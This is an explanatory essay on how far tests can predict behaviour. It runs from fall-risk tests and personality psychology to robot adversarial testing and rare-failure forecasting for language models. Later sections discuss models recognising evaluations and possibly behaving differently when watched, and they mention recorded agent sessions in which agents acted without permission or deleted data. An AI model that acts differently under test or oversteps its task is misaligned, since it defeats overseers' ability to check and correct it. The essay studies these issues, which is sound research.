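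The chance of falling also depends on how much a person walks. If a woman's risk on each walk doubles but she takes half as many walks, her chance of falling during the year stays about the same. A frail woman who hardly leaves her chair may therefore go a year without falling, while a fit woman who hikes every weekend may trip on a root and fall. If the clinician wanted to know which of them walks better, the timed test may have been accurate, and the record of falls would be misleading.

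The test seems more useful when a patient's difficulties would show up on any floor. Barry and colleagues cite an earlier review in which, among older people in good condition, those who fell were on average only 0.63 seconds slower than those who did not. In care homes and other institutions, the difference was 3.59 seconds. A test using just an armchair and three metres of floor is enough to show that someone struggles to rise from a chair at all.

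Better measurement also helps. *Gait as a vital sign* describes a version of the test for nursing-home residents that uses a single sensor on the lower back. This version recorded how people turned as well as how long they took, and its overall accuracy was 74%, better than with the time alone. A sensor worn for a week also records the patient on her own stairs, when she is tired and when nobody is watching. But it records only the walks she takes, so if she avoids the cellar steps because they frighten her, even a month of data won't show how she would manage them.

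Near-falls could provide more evidence, since people stumble more often than they fall. Earlier researchers had taught computer programs to recognise stumbles in the laboratory. In *Exploring the Application of Machine Learning for Daily‐Life Near‐Fall Detection*, Schmidt, Zieschang and colleagues (2026) tested a pre-trained program in daily life. Success in the laboratory did not establish that it would work in daily life, just as a clinician's corridor test does not establish how a patient walks elsewhere.

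### Honesty, hurry and punctuality

Psychologists have long asked whether what a person does in one situation predicts what she will do in another. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May tested the honesty of about 11,000 American schoolchildren. They secretly copied children's test answers, then let the children mark their own tests to see who changed them. They also set puzzles that children had to do with their eyes closed, which nobody could solve without peeking, and gave children chances to pocket coins.

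The average correlation between different kinds of test was about 0.23, where 0 means that a child's behaviour on one test doesn't help predict her behaviour on another, and 1 means that it predicts it perfectly. If half the children cheat on each of two tests, a correlation of 0.23 means that a child who cheats on one has about a 62% chance of cheating on the other, compared with 38% for a child who is honest on the first. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is mostly a set of habits tied to particular situations. Roger Burton reanalysed their data in 1963 and found a somewhat stronger general tendency than they had allowed for.

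In *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, Darley and Batson (1973) observed students at Princeton Theological Seminary as they walked from one building to the next, where they were to record a short talk they had prepared. Some were to talk about jobs for seminary graduates, and others about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller stops to help a man whom robbers have left half dead. An assistant told some students that they were late, told others to go straight over, and told the rest that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed twice and groaned.

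Sixteen of the 40 students helped, if only by telling someone about the man. The rate was 63% among those with time to spare, 45% among those told to go straight over and 10% among those told they were late. The students' answers to questionnaires about their religious outlook did not predict who would help. The topic of the talk made no statistically significant difference either, although 53% of those preparing to discuss the parable helped, compared with 29% of the others.

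These percentages come from very small groups, with 5 of 8 students helping in the first, 10 of 22 in the second and 1 of 10 in the third. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 24% to 91% for the students with time to spare and from under 1% to 45% for those who were late. Hurry probably reduces helping, but the study gives only a rough idea of how much. The study is even weaker evidence that the parable had no effect, because 40 students are too few to rule out a large one. Anthony Greenwald reanalysed the results in 1975 and argued that they favoured the view that thinking about the parable increases helping.

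Each student walked past the man only once, so the experiment compares different people in different conditions. Nobody knows whether a student who helped when he had time would have walked on if he had been late. To measure consistency, researchers have to follow the same people through several situations.

Walter Mischel and Philip Peake studied 63 students at Carleton College in Minnesota. They recorded 19 kinds of behaviour that ought to reflect conscientiousness, such as attending lectures, handing in work on time and keeping a tidy room, and observed most of these behaviours repeatedly. Students who were punctual with one assignment tended to be punctual with the next. But the average correlation between different kinds of behaviour was only 0.08, so knowing whether a student kept a tidy room barely helped predict whether she would hand in an essay on time.

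### Averaging over many occasions

Seymour Epstein, another psychologist, thought that these low correlations mostly reflected a poor method. A single act depends on more than the person's character, so a punctual student may be late because her bicycle has a puncture. *Temporal Stability and Cross Situational* explains that such influences tend to cancel out when researchers average a person's behaviour over many occasions.

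We can calculate how quickly this happens. Suppose researchers score people once for punctuality, and 20% of the variation in their scores comes from lasting differences between them. The other 80% comes from punctures, headaches and whatever else was peculiar to the day. Two such scores will then have a correlation of 0.2, which psychologists call the reliability of a single observation. If the researchers average 20 observations of each person, the lasting differences remain as large as before, but the accidental variation shrinks to a twentieth, from 0.8 to 0.04. The reliability of the average is therefore 0.2/(0.2 + 0.04), or about 0.83. The general rule, the Spearman-Brown formula, gives the reliability of an average of k observations when a single one has reliability r:

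reliability of the average = (k × r)/(1 + (k − 1) × r).

With r = 0.2, the formula gives a reliability of 0.56 for five observations and 0.96 for a hundred. With Hartshorne and May's average correlation of 0.23, a combined score from nine different honesty tests would have a reliability of 0.73. Epstein found a similar improvement when he asked students to keep daily records of their feelings and behaviour. He could predict little about one day from the record of another, but averages over a couple of weeks often agreed closely with averages over another couple of weeks.

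A reliable average can still be a poor guide to the next occasion. In the example with r = 0.2, the average of 20 observations has a correlation of 0.83 with another average of 20, but only 0.41 with a single new observation. Even a perfect record of someone's past would raise the second figure to no more than 0.45, because chance events also affect what happens on any one day. Epstein's reply therefore supports claims about how punctual a student usually is much more strongly than claims about whether she will be on time tomorrow.

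The formula also assumes that the later observations are of the same sort as the earlier ones. In Mischel and Peake's data, averaging each kind of behaviour over several occasions raised its average correlation with itself at other times from about 0.3 to 0.65, but raised the average correlation between different kinds of behaviour only from 0.08 to 0.13. Some of the remaining gap comes from imperfect measurement, but correcting for this raises the correlation between different kinds only to 0.13/0.65, or 0.2. If we kept observing how tidy people's rooms are, we would therefore learn a lot about their rooms but little about their essays.

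Epstein could reply that one should average over kinds of behaviour too. If 19 kinds have an average correlation of 0.13, a total score across them has a reliability of 0.74, which is enough to say with some confidence which students are more conscientious overall. That total would have a correlation of about 0.31 with a twentieth kind of behaviour if the new kind was as closely related to the others as they were to one another. Averaging the 19 kinds does not test this condition, so a researcher who had never seen students handle other people's money would have to assume that conscientiousness there goes with conscientiousness elsewhere.

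### Stable patterns of inconsistency

Averaging can also lose useful information. If one walker is steady on stairs but unsteady in crowds, and another is the reverse, their average scores might be identical, although a physiotherapist would give them different advice.

Yuichi Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright looked for such patterns in the behaviour of 84 children at a summer camp for children with behavioural problems. Over six weeks, staff recorded what each child did in five kinds of situation: when another child approached in a friendly way, when another child teased or provoked them, and when an adult praised, warned or punished them. They observed each child for more than 160 hours on average.

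Most children are more aggressive when teased than when praised, so the researchers first removed the typical effect of each situation. This left a profile of how far each child was above or below average in each of the five situations. One child might be unusually aggressive when adults warned him but not when other children teased him, and another might show the opposite pattern. The researchers then split the observations into two halves and compared each child's two profiles. For verbal aggression, the average correlation between them was 0.47. The way a child's behavior varied across situations was therefore partly a stable feature of that child.

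Mischel and his colleagues describe such features as if-then patterns, for example "if an adult warns him, then he shouts". In philosophical terms, this divides one broad disposition into several with narrower stimulus conditions. The narrower claims predict behaviour better in the kinds of situation they mention, but each needs its own evidence. We cannot infer from five sets of observations at a camp what a child does when a younger brother breaks his toy, unless we also know what about an adult's warning makes him shout.

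### What follows about character

The philosophers John Doris and Gilbert Harman used these experiments to question whether people have character traits as we ordinarily conceive of them. Their target was a view common in virtue ethics, the tradition that bases morality on traits such as honesty and courage. Doris's argument is roughly:

1. If someone has a trait such as compassion, she will behave compassionately across a wide range of relevant situations, including those that make it difficult.
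2. If such traits were widespread, behaviour would be much more consistent across situations than psychologists have found it to be.
3. Therefore, few people have such traits.

Doris accepts that people have narrower traits. A man may reliably be brave when sailing with friends in rough weather without being brave in general. Harman goes further, suggesting that there may be no such thing as character. He thinks we believe in it because of what psychologists call the fundamental attribution error, a tendency to explain what people do by what they are like and to overlook their circumstances. Both conclude that someone who wants to behave well should trust her own character less and take more care over the situations she gets into.

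Many defenders of virtue ethics accept most of the evidence. Aristotle did not think virtue was common, so it would hardly have surprised him that most students hurried past the man in the doorway. But if virtue is rare, talk of virtue is less useful for predicting what ordinary people will do, which is one of the things we use it for.

Other defenders deny that the experiments measure the right thing. Gopal Sreenivasan points out that a child who pockets some stray coins may not regard this as stealing. If so, the child can take the coins and refuse to cheat on a test while being consistent by their own standards. Similarly, Rachana Kamtekar argues that the ancient philosophers understood character as how someone reasons about her situation as a whole, and that psychologists had looked for something simpler. Darley and Batson explain their own results in a similar way. The students who were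 late were on their way to help the experimenter, who was depending on them, and some arrived looking anxious. Darley and Batson attribute their failure to stop to conflict rather than callousness. Other students apparently did not realize that the man might need help until someone asked about him later.

This reply works for the seminary study, but someone could use it to dismiss any evidence against any trait. People nearly always have some reason for what they do, so if any competing reason can excuse a failure to help, no behaviour will ever count against a person's compassion. A defender has to say in advance which reasons would excuse a compassionate person, just as a tester has to decide before the walk whether grabbing the rail is a failure.

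The disagreement also depends on how much consistency a trait requires. On a proportional account, a compassionate person need only help in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases, and Darley and Batson's percentages do not show what that proportion is. They also do not show how often people are late in ordinary life, because the experimenters chose how many students to hurry. Suppose, for simplicity, that people are either late or have time to spare, and help at the rates the experiment found. They will help about 52% of the time if they are late on a fifth of the occasions when someone needs help, but only about 21% of the time if they are late on four fifths of them.

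Later research on honesty gives defenders of traits some support. In a common type of cheating experiment, people roll a die in private and receive more money for reporting a higher number. Heck, Thielmann and colleagues (2018), in *Who lies?*, reanalysed 16 studies of dishonest behaviour and found that people who scored higher on a questionnaire measure of Honesty-Humility cheated less. This finding is hard to reconcile with Harman's suggestion that there is no character at all. It is compatible with Doris's view, since a trait can make cheating less likely on average even if many people are honest in one situation and dishonest in another.

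### Forecasts of cases that nobody has seen

People often think they know how others would act in situations that have never arisen. Stanley Milgram tested this at Yale University in the early 1960s. He told participants that they were in a memory study and asked them to give another man an electric shock each time the man made a mistake. The switches went up in steps from 15 to 450 volts. The other man was an actor and received no shocks, but the participants heard him protest or pound on the wall. If they hesitated, the experimenter told them to go on.

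Milgram described the experiment to 14 psychology students, who predicted on average that about 1% of participants would continue to 450 volts. In fact, 26 of the 40 men did. He also asked 40 psychiatrists about a version in which the participants could hear the man's cries. They thought that most people would stop by 150 volts and that about one in a thousand would reach the end, but about 62% did.

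Jerry Burger repeated part of Milgram's experiment in 2009, stopping everyone at 150 volts to spare them distress. At that point 70% were ready to continue, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's version. The original results are harder to interpret, because some participants suspected that the shocks were fake. When Gina Perry and colleagues reanalysed Milgram's records in 2020, they found that those who believed the man was in pain were more likely to disobey. But even if participants who firmly believed the shocks were real obeyed at half the reported rate, the psychiatrists' forecasts would still have been wrong by a factor of about 300.

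The psychiatrists had spent years with patients and may have been good at predicting how people behave in hospitals and at home. They had never seen anyone take orders from a scientist to hurt a stranger, so they had to rely on their general view of people.

Predictions can also go wrong in familiar situations, especially when people predict their own behaviour. About five weeks before a charity flower sale, Nicholas Epley and David Dunning asked students at Cornell University whether they would buy a daffodil. While 83% said they would, the students expected on average that 56% of their fellow students would. After the sale, 43% reported buying one. In another of their studies, students predicted that they would give $2.44 of a $5 payment to charity and that others would give $1.83. A separate group who were actually asked for the money gave $1.53.

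So the students predicted strangers' behaviour better than their own, although they knew far more about themselves. Epley and Dunning later found that self-knowledge does help in one respect. People overestimate how well they will behave, but their predictions are better than other people's at separating those who will do something from those who won't. Similarly, a physiotherapist might use a patient's forecasts to rank tasks by difficulty. A patient who expects more trouble with the bath than with the stairs may well be right about the order, even if she is too optimistic about both.

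Milgram's later experiments show that a result in one situation may reveal little about a similar one. When the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone, only about a fifth of the participants went to the end. Only 4 out of 40 went to the end when two other people, secretly working for Milgram, refused to continue. Each set of 40 gave him a fair estimate of the average for similar people in that version of the experiment. But he could not have used the first set to predict the telephone result, or any of the sets to predict how a particular man would act in a version that man had not tried. Similarly, a clinic that has timed the walker in a corridor and recorded her at home for a week knows roughly how steady she usually is in those places, but has not yet seen her walk on the deck of a ferry.

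## Tests of artificial agents

Tests of artificial agents give a good idea of how far testing can go, because a tester can restore a robot's software to the same state, change one thing and run it again. He can also make a thousand copies and have them all walk at once, and in a simulation they can fall any number of times without damage. None of this is possible with a person, so no one will ever know whether a student who stopped for the man in the doorway would have walked past him if he had been late.

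### Searching for the walk that ends in a fall

A walking robot's controller is a program that turns sensor readings into joint movements. Many controllers are neural networks that learn to walk in a simulation by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. Developers usually vary the conditions at random during training, for example by pushing the simulated robot, so that the controller learns to cope with surprises.

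*Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined two controllers for a four-legged robot. The first, a simple one, walked across flat ground without any view of the terrain. The researchers tried four standard tests in simulation: a constant push, random pushes that changed every two seconds, pushes of maximum strength in random directions, and a short blow. The force could reach 100 newtons along each axis, roughly the weight of ten kilograms. The robot never fell in 1,000 trials.

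They then trained a second neural network, the attacker, to choose the pushes. It lost points for every moment the robot stayed up, and gained points when the robot tilted, shook or strained its motors. After training, the attacker made the robot fall every time, with pushes no stronger than those in the standard tests.

These results are compatible because the attacker's sequences of pushes can all be among the rare ones that random testing misses. By the rule of three, 1,000 random trials without a fall suggest only that the robot falls in less than 0.3% of such trials. Suppose that toppling the robot takes seven pushes in a row, each in the right one of eight directions. Only about one random sequence in 2 million will work, so a tester who picks directions at random needs over 6 million trials for a 95% chance of seeing a fall. But if he can tell after each push whether the robot is leaning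 further than before, he can find the right directions one at a time, in at most 8 × 7 = 56 trials.

A directed search is most effective when warning signs precede a failure. When Shi and colleagues stopped rewarding the attacker for making the robot tilt and shake, training took 650 rounds instead of 240. They also gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the same robot with a joystick, and only three succeeded.

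The second controller had already performed well in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition in caves and tunnels. The attacker could falsify the robot's readings of its own orientation by up to three degrees, give it awkward steering commands, and apply small forces to its feet. Any two of these together made the robot fall, but none did alone, so a tester who varied one factor at a time would have missed the weakness. The commands and false readings also destabilised the real robot, and the researchers had to stop those trials early to protect it. When they limited the false readings to two degrees, the robot stayed upright.

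Such falls disprove the universal claim about the robot, but they are little evidence of how often it will fall. Shi and colleagues call the risk non-negligible because the robot's estimates of its orientation were sometimes wrong by almost three degrees even on a flat indoor floor. However, ordinary errors are not chosen to topple the robot, and the experiment did not measure how often they happen to occur in a sequence that would.

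Later work has extended directed search to humanoid robots. *Keep on Going* (2025) describes a learned attacker that concentrates on the few moments when the robot is most vulnerable, because attacks spread evenly over time are mostly wasted. Other researchers still use fixed tests. *ADP* (2026), for example, reports pushing a humanoid in four directions at seven strengths, for 28 combinations. Undirected tests can be enough to find a weakness if it is common. In *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025), a two-legged robot trained without attacks succeeded in only 12% of trials at the highest level of noise in its commands.

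### When the search finds nothing

Shi and colleagues also used their attacker to improve the competition controller. They trained it further in simulation, with a 5% chance of facing the attacker instead of random disturbances. A newly trained attacker then failed to topple the robot, even with false readings of up to five degrees.

This is good evidence that they had repaired the weakness they knew about, but much weaker evidence that no others remained. Some of their other experiments show why. In one, they rewarded the attacker only for lowering the robot's usual performance score. It learned to make the robot walk badly but never made it fall, although an attacker with better rewards did. Anyone who had tested the robot against only the first attacker could have concluded that it was safe.

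In another experiment, the researchers trained the simple controller to withstand an attacker that could push sideways in only one direction. They then trained a new attacker that could push both ways, and it toppled the robot, mostly by pushing in the direction the first attacker could not. Each search also tended to settle on a single strategy. The researchers found other failures when they changed the rewards. In these, the robot's body hit its own front leg or a knee motor exceeded its limit. They had no guarantee of finding every weakness, and they did not attack the 208 height measurements that the competition controller used to perceive the terrain.

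A search is least informative about failures that give no warning. A robot might walk steadily until one exact combination of slope, load and light occurs, and then fall. Its behaviour on similar walks would not lead the attacker towards that combination, so a directed search would do no better than a random one. The walker who is steady until June is another example.

### Estimating failures too rare to observe

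After a search finds a failure, a tester may still need to know how often it will happen. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton define the general problem as estimating the probability that a model's output has a certain property when its inputs come from a given distribution. If this probability is far below 1/n, a tester who draws n inputs will almost always find no outputs with the property, whether the probability is 10^-10 or 10^-20.

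One solution is importance sampling, in which the tester makes a rare outcome more common and then corrects for the change. If icy ramps are 100 times as common in the tests as in daily life, the tester counts each fall on one as a hundredth of a fall. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied this to harmful answers from language models. They altered a model's internal activity so that it gave such answers more often, then gave each answer less weight the more likely the alteration had made it. Their results matched those of ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

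Angell and colleagues also found that asking a model something only once can be very misleading. They put 313 harmful requests to several models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the likeliest next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they let it choose words at random according to their probabilities and sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. A single harmless answer therefore does not show that the model has no chance of giving a harmful one. Rewording a request could also change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

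Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, approached Wu and Hilton's problem by breaking a rare event into a chain of more common ones. An event with a probability of one in a billion can be treated as nine successive steps, each with a probability of one in ten, which is easy to estimate. They tested this method on very small language models, for which approximate true values were already known from 4.3 billion random runs.

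Methods that searched for inputs leading to a rare output often found none and returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton's best alternative, which recombines parts of the model's internal activity, avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. The new method was closer on average, but its errors varied more between outputs. Parulekar and Liu conclude that the choice should depend on how bad each kind of error would be. Someone who fears a catastrophe may prefer estimates that are usually too high. All these results concern single words or word fragments in models with at most four layers, so they do not show how well the methods would work for complex behaviour in large models.

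### Forecasting from near misses

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a method that can work even if no test ends in failure. Instead of asking only whether the model misbehaved, they ask how close it came. Their measure is the elicitation probability, which is the probability that a given query will produce the unwanted behaviour. The forecast has four steps:

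1. The tester draws a random sample of queries and measures the elicitation probability p of each.
2. He converts each p into a score, −log(−log p), which is higher for riskier queries. A probability of one in a million gives a score of −2.63, and one in a thousand gives −1.93.
3. He takes the ten highest scores and plots each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, implies that these points will lie close to a straight line for many distributions.
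4. He fits a line and extends it to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries that the model will receive in use. He then converts the score at that point back into a probability.

Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^-6, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^-4. Making the queries ten times rarer shrinks the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If this pattern continues, the next two tenfold steps will shrink it to 2.67 and then 1.78. The tester would expect the riskiest of 10,000 queries to produce the behaviour about once in 460 attempts, and the riskiest of 100,000 about once in 60.

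Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the results for sets of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Their forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The share rose to 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000.

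They also made forecasts with a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means that a forecast was wrong by a factor of ten:

| What they forecast | Line through the highest scores | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability of any query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
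| Share of queries above a chosen level of risk | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The new method is clearly better, but some of its errors were very large. The average error in the first row, 1.7 orders of magnitude, is a factor of about 50. If 72% of the same forecasts were wrong by less than one order of magnitude, the rest must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders on average, a factor of more than 3,000. These errors mostly concerned tiny probabilities, and the forecasts were too low only 34% of the time, but someone who relied on a single forecast could still be badly misled.

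The method gives more than the upper limit set by the rule of three because it depends on two further assumptions. The line has to stay straight beyond the sample, and the sample has to include the kinds of query that will turn out to be riskiest. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude and assumed that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution.

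Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the assumptions can fail with real prompts. They used "toxic"-labelled messages to chatbots and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all 11 models tested. They explain that a rare kind of prompt can cause such errors. If it appears once in a hundred million prompts, a million tests will probably miss it, but ten billion uses will include it about a hundred times. No forecast from common prompts can succeed if the model's responses to them carry no information about its responses to the rare ones. Similarly, a physiotherapist could measure how far the walker sways on 1,000 indoor walks and extend the line through the largest sways, but the result might be useless for predicting sway on a ferry deck.

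Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the agent instead of the forecast. They trained models so that the highest risks in a small sample would predict those in a larger one. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 without making the models more dangerous. This approach helps someone who can choose what kind of agent to build, but not a tester who has to assess an agent as it is.

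### Agents that can recognise a test

Jones and colleagues' assumption that test queries resemble later ones can fail even if the tester copies the tasks perfectly. A language model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in the two, just as a patient may walk more carefully when a physiotherapist is watching. Researchers call the ability to tell them apart evaluation awareness, a term that need not imply consciousness.

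To measure how well a model can tell tests from real conversations, researchers usually show it records of conversations and ask whether each was a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues that used 1,000 records and nine models. Given one test and one real conversation, the best model rated the test as more test-like in up to 83% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. This rose to 95% for records of agents carrying out tasks with tools.

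Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 models and 746 newer records. Scores ranged from 76% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models. However, part of what such studies measure may have little to do with tests. Every model rated conversations written by Claude models as more like real use, and the identity of the writer explained about 11% of the variation in the ratings. Li and colleagues developed a partial correction for this.

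A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested unless someone asks. Researchers therefore also look for remarks about tests in the reasoning that many models write before they answer. The rates vary widely. Li and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made such remarks in up to a third of runs in one set of deception tests, and that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) gives about 9% for Claude Opus 4.7 in one evaluation, while *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found the rate extremely low in its tests. These figures are lower bounds, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

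It is less clear how much suspecting a test changes what models do. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress remarks about being tested, and the model then became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios designed to tempt it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study in which adding or removing thoughts about tests changed how often models acted covertly, but also one by Knecht and colleagues in which doing so had at most small effects on the answers of openly available models. The effect probably depends on the model and the situation. A model may also behave worse in a test than in use because it believes nothing in the test is real.

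*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess one model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

Tests can understate how often a model misbehaves if the model recognises them. Suppose a model would misbehave in 1% of real cases but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises no tests, a tester who runs 1,000 will almost certainly see it misbehave. If it recognises 90% of them, it will misbehave in only 0.1% of tests, and there is a 37% chance that the tester will see no misbehaviour in all 1,000. A tester who saw none but knew the 90% figure could correct for it by raising the upper limit on the real rate of misbehaviour from 0.3% to 3%, provided that the model treats unrecognised tests like real use. Running more tests will not help if the model recognises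 every one.

### Agents that no test can tell apart

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models*, turns this last possibility into a theorem. He considers a tester who has only the agent's behaviour to go on, and who wants to know whether it is aligned. An alignment hypothesis θ says how the agent behaves in every possible interaction. It determines a policy

π_θ(a | h, z),

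which gives the probability of each action a after a history h, meaning everything that has happened in the interaction so far. The letter z stands for any information available to the agent that is correlated with the test, such as the style of the questions. The agent need not know for certain that it is in a test.

Two hypotheses are normatively indistinguishable under a test if they give the same probabilities to everything the tester could observe. The theorem assumes that the test covers a finite set of histories, and that there are two hypotheses whose policies agree on all of these, whatever the value of z, but disagree elsewhere. The proof then takes only a few lines:

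1. Under both hypotheses, the agent has the same probability of taking each action at every point in the test.
2. Every possible set of results is therefore equally probable under both.
3. So no rule that uses only the results can tell which hypothesis is true.

One robot might be careful everywhere, while another is careful in the laboratory but reckless outside. If they move identically in every laboratory test, repeating the tests would never distinguish them.

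The conclusion follows easily from the second assumption, because a test cannot distinguish two agents that behave identically in it. The proof does not need evaluation awareness, since two agents that ignore all signs of a test can still differ on histories that the test leaves out. Awareness makes the problem harder to avoid, however. A tester who worries about wet floors can add some to the test, but if an agent reacts to signs of the test itself, any case the tester adds may carry those signs too.

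Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that the ingredients are familiar. Unlike Arvan, he does not argue that misalignment is probable. He says that tests can reveal failures and rule out many hypotheses, and that passing one does not suggest that the agent is deceiving anyone. The theorem does not establish how many hypotheses remain after a good test or how plausible they are. As with the walker who is steady until June, their relative plausibility depends on what the tester knew beforehand.

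Santos-Grueiro also leaves open what happens when agents recognise tests only some of the time. Li and colleagues' results suggest that this is true of the models they studied, none of which came close to a perfect score. Such a model may sometimes mistake a test for real use, and when it does, its behaviour is evidence about real use. Santos-Grueiro lists other questions for later work, including how many tests are needed to separate hypotheses from a more restricted set, and whether evidence about an agent's inner workings could help.

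### Watching agents in use

Testers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real conversations. Li and colleagues examined a method that removes the last reply from a real conversation and has the model under test write a new one. They found that traces of the original writer affected whether a conversation looked real even after they had replaced the last nine messages.

Observing agents at work avoids this difficulty, because there is no test to recognise. The cases also come from actual use, which is the distribution that matters. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability while a model is deployed, which could warn developers that a failure is becoming likely.

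Some of Li and colleagues' records come from coding sessions that users of AI agents chose to publish. They include part of a 2026 collection of sessions in which agents had acted without permission, gone beyond their task or deleted data. These sessions show that agents sometimes do such things in real work, with real consequences. They cannot show how often, because the collection was selected for misbehaviour and most users do not publish their sessions. They also do not show whether earlier tests had revealed the same behaviour.

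A company that recorded every use could estimate the frequency much better. If 10,000 copies of a robot each made 1,000 walks without a fall, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about one in 3 million. But the copies share a controller, so they share any weakness it has. If thousands of customers laid the same new kind of floor in the same month, robots that had never fallen might start falling in all of their buildings.

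## Evidence about what produces the behaviour

A company that had only counted its robots' walks could not have predicted that a new kind of floor would make them fall, but an engineer who understood how the controller keeps them balanced might have. In everyday life, we similarly know that a wine glass is fragile without dropping it, because we have seen similar glasses break or know something about how glass holds together.

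### Other members of the same kind

Carnap had burnt a match that was never put in water, but he was sure it had not been soluble, because it was made of wood and other pieces of wood had not dissolved in water. Quine (1969) suggested that such claims work this way in general, so a sugar lump that never gets wet is soluble because it is of the same kind as things that do dissolve. Similarly, *Natural Kinds and Natural Kind Terms* (2008) explains that we expect future samples of copper to conduct electricity because copper is a kind of metal and all past samples of it have done so. The objects on someone's desk do not form such a kind, so if five of them float, we have no reason to expect the sixth to float.

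Quine hoped that kinds would also help with Goodman's problem, since green things seem to form a kind and grue things do not. But he found it hard to define either kinds or similarity without relying on the other. In a passage reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he describes our sense of similarity as an inborn product of natural selection, which science gradually replaces with its own standards. Biologists, for example, group whales with mammals, although a child may group them with fish. Natural selection presumably gave people a useful sense of which berries are alike, but robots are too recent for it to have given us a similar sense of which robots are alike.

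Some things that seem to be one kind are actually several. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) gives the example of jade, which is two different minerals, so tests of one may not tell us about the other. Groups of people raise a further difficulty, because people can respond to how others classify them. If a clinic tells a woman that she belongs to a group at high risk of falling, she may walk less, lose strength and become more likely to fall.

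Members of a group can also share a behaviour that the group does nothing to produce. Suppose the members of a hiking club rarely fall. If the club simply attracts steady people, joining it would not make the walker steadier. To say that belonging to a kind produces a behaviour, we have to compare it with what the same thing would have done if it had been of another kind. The psychologist Patricia Cheng proposed a measure of this in 1997, which she called causal power. For a kind k and a manifestation m, it is

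(P(m | k) − P(m | not k)) / (1 − P(m | not k)).

P(m | k) is the share of things of kind k that show the manifestation, and P(m | not k) is the share among other things. If 95% of wine glasses break when they land on a tiled floor, and 20% of other drinking vessels do, the causal power is (0.95 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20), or about 0.94. So about 94% of the vessels that would otherwise have survived would break if they were wine glasses. This holds only if being a wine glass never prevents a breakage and the two groups do not differ in any other way that affects breakage. If people tended to drop wine glasses from a greater height, the figure would be too high.

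The walker also belongs to many groups. She may be over 65, have strong legs and take sleeping pills, and each group has its own rate of falls. A narrower group resembles her more closely but has fewer tested members. Ten yes-or-no characteristics divide people into 1,024 groups, so the 2,314 participants whose data Barry and colleagues pooled would average just over two per group. This is less of a problem with robots, because new copies of one model are so alike that a test result for one applies almost equally well to the rest.

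### Knowledge of the causal basis

Someone who knows how a thing works may not need to find others like it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dispositions quotes a strict definition of a causal basis by Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson. They define it as something that, together with the stimulus, is causally sufficient for the manifestation or, if chance is involved, for the relevant chance of it. A tester who knew this causal basis and the laws of nature could in principle work out what would happen in every stimulus case. In practice, testers usually know only some of the contributing properties.

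Prior, Pargetter and Jackson argue that every disposition has a causal basis. Suppose that earlier events determine everything that happens. A fragile object is then bound to break when someone knocks it, so something about the situation must be sufficient to break it. As the Stanford entry points out, this does not show that the basis is distinct from the disposition. Some philosophers think that an electron's charge is a disposition with no separate basis, since electrons seem to have no parts whose arrangement could explain it. If so, physicists can predict what an untested electron would do only from how other electrons behave. A walker does have parts, and we can learn about many of them without watching her walk.

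Different walkers can stay upright for different reasons. Prior and her colleagues argue that having a disposition means having some causal basis or other. A robot and a person may therefore be equally steady, even though a doctor's knowledge of muscles doesn't help predict what the robot would do.

### How a few tests can cover many cases

Suppose we know that raising any of the ten factors always makes walking harder. If chance plays no part, a walker who stays upright with all ten at their highest level would stay upright in all 10 billion combinations, so one test is enough for the universal claim. If chance does play a part, the tester can repeat the hardest walk. After about 3,000 such walks without a fall, the rule of three puts the walker's risk below 0.1% on that walk, and therefore on every easier one. This limit applies to each case separately, so it holds whatever measure the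 tester uses.

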